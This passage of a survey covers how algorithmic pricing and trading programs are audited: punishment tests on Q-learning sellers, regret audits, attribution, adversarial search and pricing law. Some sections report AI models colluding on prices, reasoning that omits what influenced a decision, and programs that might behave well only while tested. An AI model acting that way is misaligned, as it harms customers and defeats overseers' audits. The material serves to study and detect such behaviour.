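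Quite different traders can produce similar prices, so a model that matches past prices may still be wrong about how traders behave. In Hashimoto and colleagues' comparison, the model with rule-switching traders also reproduced all four patterns and came closer to the real decay rate. The two models could predict different effects from a tax on trading, and their fit to past prices would not show which prediction to trust.

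Price impact is also hard to extrapolate. Suppose a firm has seen an order for 100 shares move the price by 0.1p. If impact grows in proportion to order size, 10,000 shares will move the price by 10p. If impact grows with the square root of order size, as many studies of large orders have found, they will move the price by only 1p. A simulator tuned on small orders could use either rule. Xu and colleagues therefore want simulated impact checked against real trades of the relevant size.

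Tests on live prices remove some of these doubts, because a program's training data can't include events that haven't happened yet. But in LiveTradeBench, one of the live tests that Xu and colleagues examine, the trades have no fees or spreads, and they don't affect the real market because they are simulated.

Testing one program also reveals little about what happens when many firms use similar ones. Goldstein argues that studying each algorithm in isolation is not enough. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, has warned that shared models and data could make firms trade alike, though customising the models may reduce this effect. Xu and colleagues suggest varying the number of simulated traders that share a model, then measuring how closely their orders move together and how large the worst losses become.

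## Auditing a trained policy from the inside

Suppose a firm lets an auditor run its trained program as often as needed and read every number inside it. The auditor still has to find out what the program does, why, and what it would do with other partners or rivals.

Each of these tasks is harder when there is no reference answer. In the three-cell corridor, an auditor can compute the optimal policy and mark every departure from it as a mistake. In the market with two sellers, the best price depends on how the rival behaves, so an auditor can't tell from the program's prices alone which ones are errors. Several explanations can predict the same prices, and no test covers every rival the program might meet.

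*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) separates claims that auditors often treat as one. Re-running a program can confirm that a record of its decisions is accurate, and a short list of rules can summarise that record, but neither shows why the program made a decision. Economists who study pricing programs can all reproduce the same behaviour, but they explain it differently.

### A forced price cut

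Calvano and colleagues measured the impulse response of their trained sellers by forcing one to undercut the other for a single period and then letting both policies run as usual. The rival lowered its price too, and within a few periods both sellers returned to the old level. Calvano and colleagues read this as a reward-punishment scheme, in which the rival's response makes undercutting unprofitable and so keeps prices high.

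Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test on their 1,024 pairs of sellers after freezing the policies by switching off learning and random exploration. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, by an average of 0.303, from 1.775 to about the competitive price. In 1,006 pairs, both sellers returned to their earlier prices or price cycle. The initial price cut was unprofitable in 946 pairs. On average, it raised the seller's profit by 0.035 at first and lowered its later discounted profit by 0.208.

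Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirm the pattern but dispute that it shows a punishment mechanism. They ran further tests on the same policies to check whether it does.

### Is it punishment?

They first forced a seller to raise its price to 1.925 instead of cutting it. In 960 pairs the rival again lowered its price, to about 1.51 on average, and both sellers then returned to their normal prices. Epivent and Lambin had already found this in the same market. Because the rival responds to a price rise as it does to a cut, it isn't reacting specifically to undercutting.

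They also examined the return to the old prices. When two frozen policies never randomise, each pair of prices determines the next. There are only 225 possible pairs, so play must eventually repeat. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of sellers, all 225 starting points lead to the same prices or the same cycle of prices, so these sellers would return to normal after any disturbance.

Prices return more often and faster after a forced cut when the sellers have been trained. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled the tables with random numbers, prices returned after 70.4% of forced cuts and took 14 periods on average. With trained sellers, prices returned after 99.2% of cuts and took five periods on average.

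These two tests show that the impulse response is weak evidence for punishment, but they are not evidence against punishment. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) lists all 101 Nash equilibria of a version of the market with three prices: 1.473, 1.699 and 1.925. In one of them, a seller charges 1.699 if both sellers charged 1.699 last time or both charged 1.473, and charges 1.473 otherwise.

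If one seller cuts its price to 1.473 while its rival charges 1.699, its profit rises from 0.304 to 0.310, then drops to 0.223 in the next period, when both charge 1.473. Both then return to 1.699. This response is a punishment, and it makes the cut unprofitable. But a seller that raises its price to 1.925 triggers the same response, and all nine pairs of prices lead back to 1.699. Real punishment can therefore produce both patterns that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found.

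In another test, each program faced a rival playing grim trigger, and both started at a cooperative price. Of the 2,048 programs, 1,577 undercut within four periods, after which the rival charged the competitive price for ever. Those 1,577 programs therefore had no general rule of cooperating with any rival that would punish a cut. The test is weaker evidence about how the programs themselves respond to undercutting, because a frozen program cannot learn that it has met an unfamiliar rival.

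Lopes de Moraes and De Losso hand-wrote two punishing policies in tables of the same size, one that forgave the rival and one that never did. Both worked as intended, so the size of the table was not the obstacle.

### New partners

To test whether the programs had learned strategies they could use elsewhere, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from separate training runs, a form of cross-play, and kept learning off so they could not adapt. Across 2,000 random matchings, the collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, and in 7.4% of matchings prices ended below the competitive level. Eschenbaum and Meylahn found a similar fall, from 0.65 to 0.14, on an index based on profits.

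This rules out the idea that each program had learned to keep prices high with any similarly trained rival, but the original pairs may still have used punishment. Suppose a seller that protects a price of 1.699 with the three-price rule meets one that protects 1.925 in the same way. They alternate forever between both charging 1.473 and each charging its own preferred price, although each has a sound punishment rule. But different target prices can't fully explain the trained sellers' results, because programs from pairs that had settled on the same price did just as badly together, with an index of 0.138.

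Whether high prices survive re-matching also depends on what the programs observe. In 2022, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn found that high prices survived if each program saw only its own last price. Such a program can't react to a rival's price cut, so punishment cannot explain its high prices.

### The best possible deviation

The most informative test measures how much more a seller could earn against its own partner by changing its policy. With the partner's policy fixed, the seller faces a Markov decision process that a computer can solve exactly. In an equilibrium such as the three-price example, the gain is zero. The trained sellers could have earned 17.5% more on average, and only 124 of the 2,048 were already playing a best response. Both sellers were doing so in only one pair.

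This is consistent with the finding that undercutting loses money, because the impulse-response test has the seller undercut once and then return to its own policy, whereas the best response also optimizes every later price. In a Markov decision process, if changing a single action doesn't help in any state, a longer plan can't help either. A profitable plan must therefore pass through states where the seller's own policy sets a suboptimal price.

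As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read the original study, Calvano and colleagues looked for profitable single changes only along the sellers' usual path, where the average loss was 0.2%. Both results can be right, because the programs had much less practice away from that path. The number of prices the programs have to practise also matters. With the same amount of training, the collusion index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.23 with 200.

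The 17.5% gain is good evidence that punishment does not fully protect the high prices, since a rival that planned ahead could profit by breaking the arrangement. Punishment may still have helped create those prices. Q-learning updates its estimates one action at a time, so a response that made single price cuts unprofitable may have been enough to discourage them during training. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that the response may deter simple cuts. Testing frozen policies cannot show how they arose, so researchers would also have to vary the training.

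These results come from a small market with two sellers and one demand formula, in which each policy was a table. Most of the programs trained for a fixed time rather than until their behaviour stabilised. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs to the original stopping rule, the average gain from a best response fell to 10.4%. A neural network might respond more sensibly to unfamiliar prices, because what it learns at one price affects its choices at nearby ones.

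Eschenbaum and Meylahn propose a less demanding check that needs only the map from one pair of prices to the next. They look for bottlenecks by counting how many states can return to normal only through the same state. Across 1,800 pairs of Q-learning sellers, bottleneck strength had a correlation of 0.67 with profit. A bottleneck could be a punishment state, but the map alone doesn't show whether passing through it costs a seller enough to deter it. They therefore suggest using the method to choose which policies to investigate, not as proof of collusion. The method also misses grim triggers, and the number of states grows quickly, reaching more than 11 million for three sellers with 15 prices and a memory of two periods.

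### A trade that looks like a mistake

Whether a trading program is wrong to do nothing also depends on what its policy does next. In *When Is Inaction a Mistake?*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) audited 50 programs in a simulated market. They had trained the programs with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that improves a neural policy in small steps. A program could bet on a price rise, bet on a fall or hold nothing, and each change of position cost money. Its inputs were its current position and a noisy signal of where the price was heading.

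Because Zeng and colleagues had built the market, they could calculate how an optimal trader would act. They flagged a program if it almost always did nothing at moments that accounted for more than 10% of the possible gains from trading. The table shows how the result changed with the comparison used.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| An optimal trader that remembers all past signals | 49 of 50 programs flagged |
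| The optimal trader's values, averaged over what the program can see | 38 of 50 flagged |
| Make one recommended trade, then let the program continue | 99.3% of the apparent missed gain becomes a loss |
| Use the recommended rule at every step | All 50 programs improve |

The second comparison is fairer because the program sees only the latest signal, and the same signal means more after a run of similar ones. The third result is more surprising. Suppose buying and selling a share each cost £1, and the share should earn 60p in the next period and 10% less in each period after that. Holding it for ten periods earns £3.91, or £1.91 after costs. If the program would sell it again after one period, the same purchase loses £1.40. Buying is therefore profitable only if the program's later decisions change too.

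An auditor who tested trades one at a time would conclude that the programs were right not to trade, although all 50 would have done better under a different rule. The test that forced the seller to cut its price had the same weakness, because it changed one action and then returned to the old policy.

Zeng and colleagues then tried a simple fix on recorded Bitcoin prices. If a program was likely to do nothing while buyers or sellers strongly dominated the market, their rule took the dominant side and held the position for an hour. They chose the settings on 2024 data and tested them on 2025 data. The rule improved 46 of 50 programs, by an average of 135 basis points (1.35 percentage points) a day.

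Almost all of this gain came from trading less. Profit before costs fell slightly, while trading costs fell by 139 basis points a day. At 1.5 basis points per unit traded, that is about 92 fewer units a day. The result doesn't show that the programs became profitable, or that the signal was useful. Zeng and colleagues also couldn't run the full audit on Bitcoin, because nobody can compute the optimal trader for a real market.

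### Which inputs matter

Auditors can't list every state of a large neural network's policy, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did for theirs, but they can use feature attribution, which scores each input's contribution to a decision. A popular method, SHAP, adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the output.

SHAP scores can hide how sharply a policy responds to a rival's price cut, which is the difference that matters in the punishment dispute. Suppose one policy charges 1.90 if both sellers' last prices were high and 1.50 otherwise. Another charges 1.50 plus 0.20 for each high price. When both prices were high, SHAP gives each price a score of 0.20 under either policy, measured from the case where both were low. But if only the rival cuts its price, the first policy charges 1.50 and the second charges 1.70.

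Attribution can still find inputs that matter. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) examines neural policies that choose the next stop on a delivery route. Altering the stop with the highest attribution score changed the decision in about half of all steps. However, three attribution methods did almost equally well on this test while highlighting different kinds of input. A comparison with networks with random weights showed that some of the scores came from the network's design rather than anything it had learned.

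The direction of a feature's effect may be harder to find than its size. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests SHAP on features inside a language model. The correlation between SHAP's scores and the features' measured effects was about 0.26 for importance, but close to zero for direction. An auditor of a pricing program needs to know the direction, because lowering a price after a rival's cut is very different from raising it. Even the standard tests of whether an explanation is faithful can rank the same two explanations differently, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026).

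### Replacing the network with a few rules

Policy extraction replaces the network with a simpler model. The auditor records the network's decisions in many states and fits a small decision tree or a formula to them. A tree for a pricing program might set the price at 1.47 if the rival charged less than 1.60.

For simple tasks a single line can be enough. *ReShap* (2026) compares two extraction methods on CartPole, a standard task in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart. The older method, SILVER, describes one network's decision boundary as

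$$-0.5x-0.687\dot{x}-1.09\theta-\dot{\theta}-0.018=0,$$

where $x$ is the cart's position, $\theta$ is the pole's angle, and a dot marks a speed. The network pushes the cart one way on one side of this boundary and the other way on the other side. For a network trained with PPO, the weight on position is only −0.193, so that network reacts less to a cart that is off centre. *ReShap*'s own formulas balanced the pole about as well as SILVER's.

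A rule inferred from recorded decisions can fail in states that the record doesn't contain. Suppose two sellers always charge 1.775. The rule "charge 1.775" matches every recorded decision but misses what happens after a price cut. The auditor must force the program into unusual states and check the rules there too. Even then, a rule that matches the network need not describe how the network works. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) makes the related point that programs trained to meet a written specification can meet it equally well while relying on different parts of it.

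### Searching for a winning opponent

An auditor can look for an opponent that beats a policy instead of trying to explain the policy. Wang, Gleave and colleagues did this with KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They froze KataGo and trained an adversary only to beat it. The adversary could query KataGo's network but not read its parameters.

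An adversary trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train the Go program KataGo won more than 97% of games against a version of KataGo that was stronger than any human. It still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move. The adversary was weak enough at Go that amateurs could beat it. It beat KataGo by luring it into forming a ring of stones and then capturing the whole group. Human experts learned to use the same trick.

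Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer added hand-made positions from the attack to its training. The original adversary stopped winning, but a new one won 91% of games with a different trick. Another used a larger ring and won 56% even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.
- Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against a series of nine adversaries. A fresh adversary then won 81% of games at a lower search setting, using less than 5% of the defender's training computation.
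- They replaced the type of neural network. The new program also lost to the ring attack, so the old design was not the cause.

A search can prove that a policy has a weakness, but it proves little when it finds none, because a better exploiter may win far more often, as happened with DORA. Three of KataGo's nine successive versions looked safer than the last, which Tseng and colleagues attributed to adversaries that got stuck during training. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports a similar problem in tests of six defences against 432 attackers. The strongest attackers differed between defences, so an auditor who reuses an attack that worked elsewhere may wrongly conclude that a policy is safe.

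In Go, the auditor can search for opponents that beat the program, because losing is bad for its owner. In a market, searching for the rival that earns the most from a pricing program can uncover a risk to the program's owner, but to find a risk to customers, the auditor would have to search for rivals with which the program keeps prices high.

### Looking inside the network

Probing tests whether a network's internal numbers contain a particular piece of information. An auditor records these numbers while the policy runs, then trains a simple model, called a probe, to predict the information from them. For a pricing program, the probe might try to predict whether a rival has just undercut its price.

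*IRumAI* (2026) uses a probe of this kind to predict an opponent's hidden cards from the network of a program that plays Indian rummy. The 13 cards the probe rated most likely included 47.2% of the opponent's hand, nearly ten percentage points more than with card counting. The network had apparently picked up clues from the cards the opponent took and discarded, although it wasn't explicitly trained to track them.

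A probe can find information inside a policy that the policy doesn't use. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains that showing use requires an intervention, in which a researcher changes the internal numbers and checks whether the network's decisions change as expected. If an auditor altered the part of a pricing network that recorded a rival's undercut and the price stayed the same, the network would not be using that record to punish the rival.

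Language models can also answer questions about their opponents. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares a model's answers about its opponent's strategy with the results of probes, which may find information in the model's internal numbers that is missing from its answers.

### Reading the written reasoning

A language model that sets prices often writes out its reasoning first, and reading that reasoning seems like the easiest way to find out why it chose a price. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) compared the written reasoning of nine models with their prices in markets with two and three sellers. They listed the causal links stated in each model's reasoning, then used statistical tests to see which past prices, sales and profits helped predict later ones.

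In the two-seller market, GPT-5's reasoning matched these tests best, with a score of 0.94 out of 1. Its profit gain was 0.56, so it combined accurate reasoning with high prices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a profit gain of 0.98 but a matching score of only 0.68. Lee and Park found no significant relationship between the two measures across the nine models, though nine is too few to rule one out.

The paper concludes that monitoring the reasoning cannot serve as the only safeguard. The evidence supports this, but the subtitle goes too far in saying that such monitoring "cannot detect collusion". The Claude models wrote openly about cooperating and priced accordingly, so a reader could have caught them. The six open-source models never used cooperative language, and five of them earned less than they would have at the competitive price. The reasoning text was therefore informative, even though high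 accuracy scores did not mean low prices.

The statistical tests can also miss connections between sellers. In one three-seller market, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about all its rivals, but the tests found only one link between the sellers' prices. If prices have settled, such tests have little movement to detect. A seller could be ready to respond to a price cut that never comes, and only a forced cut would reveal it.

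Models may also leave out what influenced them. Lee and Park cite 2025 work by Yanda Chen and colleagues, who added hints to questions and found that reasoning models mentioned using the hints less than 20% of the time.

### Policies built to be readable

A trained network can be hard to explain, so a developer can instead train a readable policy from the start. A differentiable decision tree begins with soft choices at each branch, so ordinary reinforcement learning can adjust them gradually. *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (2026) adds a penalty that pushes each branch to depend on only a few inputs. The auditor then reads the tree that makes the decisions, not an approximation of a network.

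This doesn't have to reduce performance much. In *Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees* (2026), trees with 51–79% fewer parameters than comparable neural networks performed about as well in most tasks. In one task, though, they scored about 246 and 258, which was 12 to 27 points below the networks. Trees can also grow too large to read unless the training method trims them.

Each seller's table has only 225 entries, so anyone can look up how a program responds to a price cut. But whether that response deters the cut also depends on the other seller's table. Readable policies make this easier to calculate, as the exact best responses showed.

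In *SHARP*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to trading with language models. Their program follows a limited list of written rules, such as reducing its forecasts of gains by 30% when the VIX, an index of expected swings in US share prices, is above 25. After a period of training, one language model looks for rules behind the worst days and another proposes small changes to those rules. The program keeps a change only if the changed rules do well enough on separate data, and the rules stay fixed during the final test. When the researchers let the model rewrite its instructions freely, its return on a group of technology shares fell from about +33% to −12%. This suggests that limits on rule changes can help performance, although it is a single comparison in one sector.

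The rules are easier to check than the way the model uses them. The language model applies the rules itself and lists the ones it used, but this list, like other written reasoning, may not match what it did. An auditor could test the VIX rule by changing the index from 24.9 to 25.1 and keeping all other inputs the same. If the model lists the rule but its forecasts of gains don't fall by 30%, it isn't following the rule as written.

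## Auditing from market data, and what the law asks

A competition authority may have only a seller's past prices and sales, or the orders that reached an exchange. It rarely starts with a trained policy that it can run and read. Unlike laboratory tests, these records show what the program did in the real market. This matters because a pricing program could behave well only when it is being tested, just as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleanly when their software detected an emissions test.

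### Testing a seller for regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a statistical test that uses only one seller's records. They reason that a seller who charges the most profitable price, given the market it faces, is competing and not colluding. Any seller can meet this standard, whatever its rivals do. The standard also allows prices to move together for innocent reasons, such as when hotels in a business district all charge more during the week because demand is higher.

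The test estimates swap regret (the gain from replacing each price with its best alternative), which Hartline and colleagues call calibrated regret. For every period, the auditor needs the price charged, the quantity sold and the program's probability of choosing each possible price, but not the program's code or the rivals' prices.

External regret compares the seller's profit only with what one fixed price would have earned, so it would miss some collusion. Suppose two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and customers value each product at a random amount between 0 and 1. Competing sellers would charge about 0.50 and 0.55, but the second seller charges 0.66 instead. The first can recognise customers who value both products at 0.5 or less, so it charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. It earns 0.178 per customer, while the best single price would earn 0.177, so it has no external regret.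 But swap regret includes the 0.013 in profit that it would gain by replacing 0.66 with 0.60.

Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, show that the problem doesn't depend on special knowledge about customers. In their example, one seller steers a mean-based learner so that both earn more than in any correlated equilibrium, yet neither has external regret in the long run.

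### An audit with two prices

Suppose a shop charges £10 on 90% of days and £8 on the other 10%, choosing at random each morning. 40% of potential customers buy at £10, and 60% buy at £8. The refined audit has four steps.

The auditor first estimates each day's sales at both prices, although the shop charges only one price a day. On a day when the shop charges £8, the auditor divides the sales of 0.6 per potential customer by the 10% probability of that price, and records 6 for £8 and 0 for £10. On a £10 day, the auditor divides sales of 0.4 by the 90% probability of that price, and records 0.44 for £10 and 0 for £8. Over many days, the entries average 0.6 for £8 and 0.4 for £10, which are the true sales per potential customer.

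In the second step, the auditor calculates what the shop would have gained by replacing each price with the other, and adds up the gains. This requires the shop's cost per item, which the auditor may not know. In the third step, the auditor therefore repeats the calculation for every plausible cost and keeps the lowest result. The table gives amounts per potential customer.

| Assumed cost | Profit at £8 | Profit at £10 | Estimated regret |
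|---|---|---|---|
| £2 | £3.60 | £3.20 | £0.36 |
| £3 | £3.00 | £2.80 | £0.18 |
| £4 | £2.40 | £2.40 | £0 |
| £5 | £1.80 | £2.00 | £0.02 |

If the shop's cost was £2, then on the 90% of days when it charged £10, it would have made £0.40 more profit each day by charging £8.

Finally, the auditor adds a margin for statistical error to the estimate and compares the total with twice the regret that the authority tolerates. If the authority tolerates £0.05, the limit is £0.10. A shop whose cost lies between £2 and £3 fails, because even the most favourable cost in that range gives an estimate of £0.18. If a cost of £4 is also plausible, the estimate falls to zero, and the shop passes if the margin for error is below £0.10.

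That margin is the main practical difficulty. Write $k$ for the number of prices, $\bar p$ for the highest price, $r$ for the tolerated regret, $\alpha$ for the accepted chance of a wrong verdict, and $\underline\pi$ for the smallest probability the program gives to any price it uses. Hartline and colleagues guarantee a reliable verdict after

$$T \ge 2\ln\!\Big(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\Big)\Big(\frac{k\bar p}{r}\Big)^2\Big(\frac{1}{\underline\pi}+1\Big)^2$$

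periods. With enough data, a seller whose regret is at most $r$ passes with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and one whose regret is at least $2r$ at every plausible cost fails with the same probability. The guarantee does not cover sellers in between.

For the shop, with $\alpha = 0.05$, the formula gives about 197 million periods. A program that changed its price every second would need more than six years, and a shop that changed it daily would need over half a million years. After 1,000 days the margin alone is about £22, so the shop fails the test whatever its cost. The formula covers the worst case, and a better test might need much less data. Hartline and colleagues recommend the method for online markets with very frequent transactions and leave finding a less demanding test as an open problem.

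The 2024 version also required a program to use every possible price now and then. The refined version lets sellers avoid some prices, but the auditor then assumes the worst about them. If a shop charges £2.99 and never £3.00, the auditor assumes that £3.00 would have sold just as much, which adds at most a penny per sale to the estimated regret. But if the shop with two prices had always charged £10, the auditor would have to assume that everyone would have bought at £8, which makes the estimated regret £1.60 at a cost of £4. A frozen policy that settles on one price will therefore usually fail the audit, even if the price is competitive. To avoid this, a seller can have its program choose a random price in a small share of periods.

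### Who passes and who fails

A seller passes the audit if its prices fit competitive behaviour at some plausible cost. Failing doesn't prove collusion, because it can also mean that the seller was bad at setting prices or recorded too little data. Under this proposal, the seller has to show that it competes. The verdict covers only the period audited, so a seller that tosses a coin to choose between a colluding program and a competitive one passes if the coin picks the competitive one.

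When an authority is uncertain about sellers' costs, some sellers can pass an audit while prices stay high. Hartline and colleagues simulated two Q-learning sellers without memory, with costs of 0.1 and 0.2, in 100 runs of a million periods each. Most runs ended with prices of 0.60 and 0.65, well above the competitive 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a limit of 0.006, the seller fails if the authority knows its cost but passes if the authority considers 0.3 possible, even though the seller's program had the correct cost throughout. Hartline and colleagues suggest that authorities investigate what costs are reasonable, and that companies selling pricing software log the costs their customers enter.

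Auditing only one seller can also miss the cause of high prices. The no-regret program that learned high prices from a randomising rival would pass the audit, and the rival would fail only if somebody audited it too. Hartline concedes that an audit can't distinguish a seller who raises prices strategically from one who charges too much out of ignorance, and he would treat both as uncompetitive.

The test is harsh on honest sellers with poor programs. Hartline and colleagues answer that good learning methods are easy to obtain, so a firm that wants profit has no reason to use a bad one. That is reasonable for an airline, but less so for a small shop with few sales. The test also penalises low prices. If the shop's cost is known to be at least £5 and it charges £8 on 90% of days, its regret is at least £0.18 and it fails, although its customers are better off. An authority concerned about customers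 could count only the gains from lowering prices, but that would be a different test from the one Hartline and colleagues analysed.

The standard could not be much stricter without ruling out competent learning. As explained in the discussion of regret, learners may fail to reach an equilibrium in which information about one another has no value. Hartline and colleagues illustrate the reason with three actions. Suppose that over 100 rounds, actions A, B and C earn 0.5, −1 and 0 in each of the first 50 rounds, and −1, 1 and 0 in each of the last 50. A learner with no swap regret must play A at first, because the rewards might never change. After they change, it can play A for at most 25 more rounds, because beyond that it would have earned more by replacing A with C. It must play B in the remaining rounds, so it earns at least 25 in total, whereas playing any single action throughout would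 have earned at most 0. The learner gained by adapting to the change in rewards, and in a market, rewards depend partly on what rivals do. A law that forbade programs from gaining any useful information from one another's behaviour would therefore also forbid learning that leads to competitive prices.

### What orders reveal about traders

An auditor of a financial market also can't tell from public data who placed an order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Simulated Financial Markets*, built a market to study what an outsider could infer from its order book. An asset pays a random amount at the end of each episode. One trader receives an accurate estimate of this payoff and learns when to buy or sell 100 or 200 units, while another trades at random. In one version, a single market maker follows a fixed rule. In another, two market makers have less accurate estimates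 than the informed trader's and learn how wide to set their spreads and how much to offer.

Under the fixed rule, the market maker raises its prices after net buying and lowers them after net selling, so its public quotes contain clues about the orders. The informed trader learned to hide its orders when the price was far from its own estimate. Learning traders may therefore become harder to detect simply because hiding raises their profit.

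An informed trader can delay detection by trading less often. Suppose the random trader's net order at each step averages zero, with a standard deviation of 100 units. If the informed trader buys 100 units at every step, its total after 16 steps is 1,600, four times the standard deviation of the random total. If it buys at only one step in four, its total takes about 256 steps to reach the same multiple, and the episode may end before then.

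Finding an informed trader is also different from finding collusion. The colluding speculators described earlier each bought 3 lots of a share worth 12 more than its price. If the share were worth only 9 more, competing speculators would also buy 3 lots each. The price rises by 6 either way, so an auditor who doesn't know the share's true value can't tell collusion from competition, just as an auditor who doesn't know a shop's cost can't.

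The auditor could look for punishment by checking whether one trader trades more aggressively after another places an unusually large order. This test would miss the collusion that Dou and colleagues traced to a learning error, because that collusion involves no punishment.

Supervisors have better data than the public. European trading venues keep records that identify the firm behind each order and, where an algorithm made the decision, the algorithm. With these records a supervisor can follow one program's orders over time, but it still has to estimate what information the program had about the asset's value.

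### Agreements and independent learners

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. In 1993 the US Supreme Court described tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without an agreement, as "not in itself unlawful". Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, explained the difficulty of banning it in 1988 when he asked how a court could order a firm to set prices without regard to its competitors' likely reactions. Courts can infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence, but parallel prices alone are not enough.

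Two firms that train their programs separately would therefore probably not break this law, even if their prices rose to the monopoly level. The regret audit would set a stricter standard. A seller that keeps charging 1.925 because its rival would punish any price cut has high regret and fails the audit, although no law forbids it from considering how its rival would react. Applying the audit to such sellers would probably require a new law.

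European Union law also covers concerted practices, in which firms knowingly coordinate without a full agreement. The EU's Court of Justice allows firms to adapt intelligently to what competitors do or are likely to do, but not to influence one another through direct or indirect contact. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent agencies a message about a cap on their discounts. The court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from the cap. Programs that only observe each other's public prices have no comparable contact.

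The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat an algorithm as under the control of the firm that uses it, so a firm that takes part in illegal coordination can't escape liability by pointing out that software set the price. Liability still requires an agreement or a concerted practice.

### The RealPage case

The most prominent case about pricing software is against RealPage, which sells programs that recommend rents to landlords. The US Department of Justice and eight states sued the company in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants in January 2025. According to Mondaq's *DOJ’s Proposed Settlement With Property Manager Targets Algorithmic Pricing Coordination*, the complaint alleged that landlords gave RealPage confidential data, such as agreed rents and occupancy rates, which the software used to recommend rents to their competitors.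 Mondaq's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision* describes the department's position that the landlords could break the law without communicating directly.

A federal judge approved RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to stop using landlords' confidential data to calculate rents for their competitors. Under the terms the department announced in November 2025, RealPage may still use confidential data to train its models, but only if the data are at least 12 months old.

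In July 2026 the department proposed a similar settlement with Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 apartments. For five years, the settlement would bar the company's pricing software, including any it develops itself, from using competitors' confidential data, pooling such data across properties with different owners, or setting minimum prices from competitors' information.

These settlements are weak evidence of how a court would rule. Willow Bridge settled without a trial or an admission, although Mondaq writes that the department "found" that businesses opted into collusion by adopting the software. North Carolina's separate case against RealPage was still active when the judge approved the settlement, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

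Renters brought their own lawsuits, and in October 2026 a federal judge in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements worth about $360 million (Monterose, 2026, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*). A legal expert quoted in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) calls the approval "not the final word necessarily" on algorithmic pricing.

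Appeals courts have reached different results in cases about hotels. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that used the same pricing software, which did not pool their confidential data. In 2026 the Third Circuit, which includes New Jersey, revived claims against Atlantic City casino-hotels. Mondaq describes this as deepening a split between the courts. Both cases concern a common supplier, so neither decides how the law treats competitors that develop separate programs.

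*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) cites a study of American apartment rents by Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim as part of the growing evidence that pricing algorithms can raise prices in practice. Such evidence of harm doesn't establish an agreement either, and a court must still find one even if rents are high.

### State laws on pricing software

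An amendment to California's competition law, in force since January 2026, prohibits using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and coercing another firm to follow the algorithm's recommendations. A common pricing algorithm is one that two or more firms use and that draws on competitors' data. New York's law, in force since December 2025, prohibits landlords from setting rents with software that combines data from several landlords to recommend rents or other lease terms. New Jersey followed in 2026 with one law on algorithmic rent-setting and another on surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses personal data to decide what to charge each customer.

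Under the California and New York laws, a landlord can still use a program that learns only from the landlord's own rents and vacancies. Hartline and colleagues therefore overstate what the laws do when they describe them as complete bans on algorithms and argue that they will obstruct useful learning. San Francisco's 2024 ordinance also allows such programs. It targets software that processes competitors' non-public data, although Hartline and colleagues describe it as banning all algorithmic rent-setting. Their mathematical result counts against a broader rule that would prohibit programs from learning about each other through the market. They support closer scrutiny of shared suppliers and of data flows that combine competitors' confidential information.

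A federal bill, S.232, would presume an agreement when competitors share confidential information through a pricing algorithm to raise prices. It would also let authorities audit pricing algorithms. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee in January 2025 and was still a proposal in mid-2026.

A firm that uses a black-box policy can comply with limits on data, because an auditor can check the inputs and training records without understanding the network. The firm can also record the policy's prices, sales and probabilities for a regret audit. Proving that the network has not learned to punish price cuts would be much harder. Current laws don't require this proof, so independent learners could keep prices high while meeting every restriction on data.

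### Rules for trading programs

Financial supervisors have concentrated on preventing accidents. In August 2012 faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Market Access Rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed set financial limits or appear to be mistakes, and to review these controls every year. A broker can apply these controls to any program without knowing why it placed an order.

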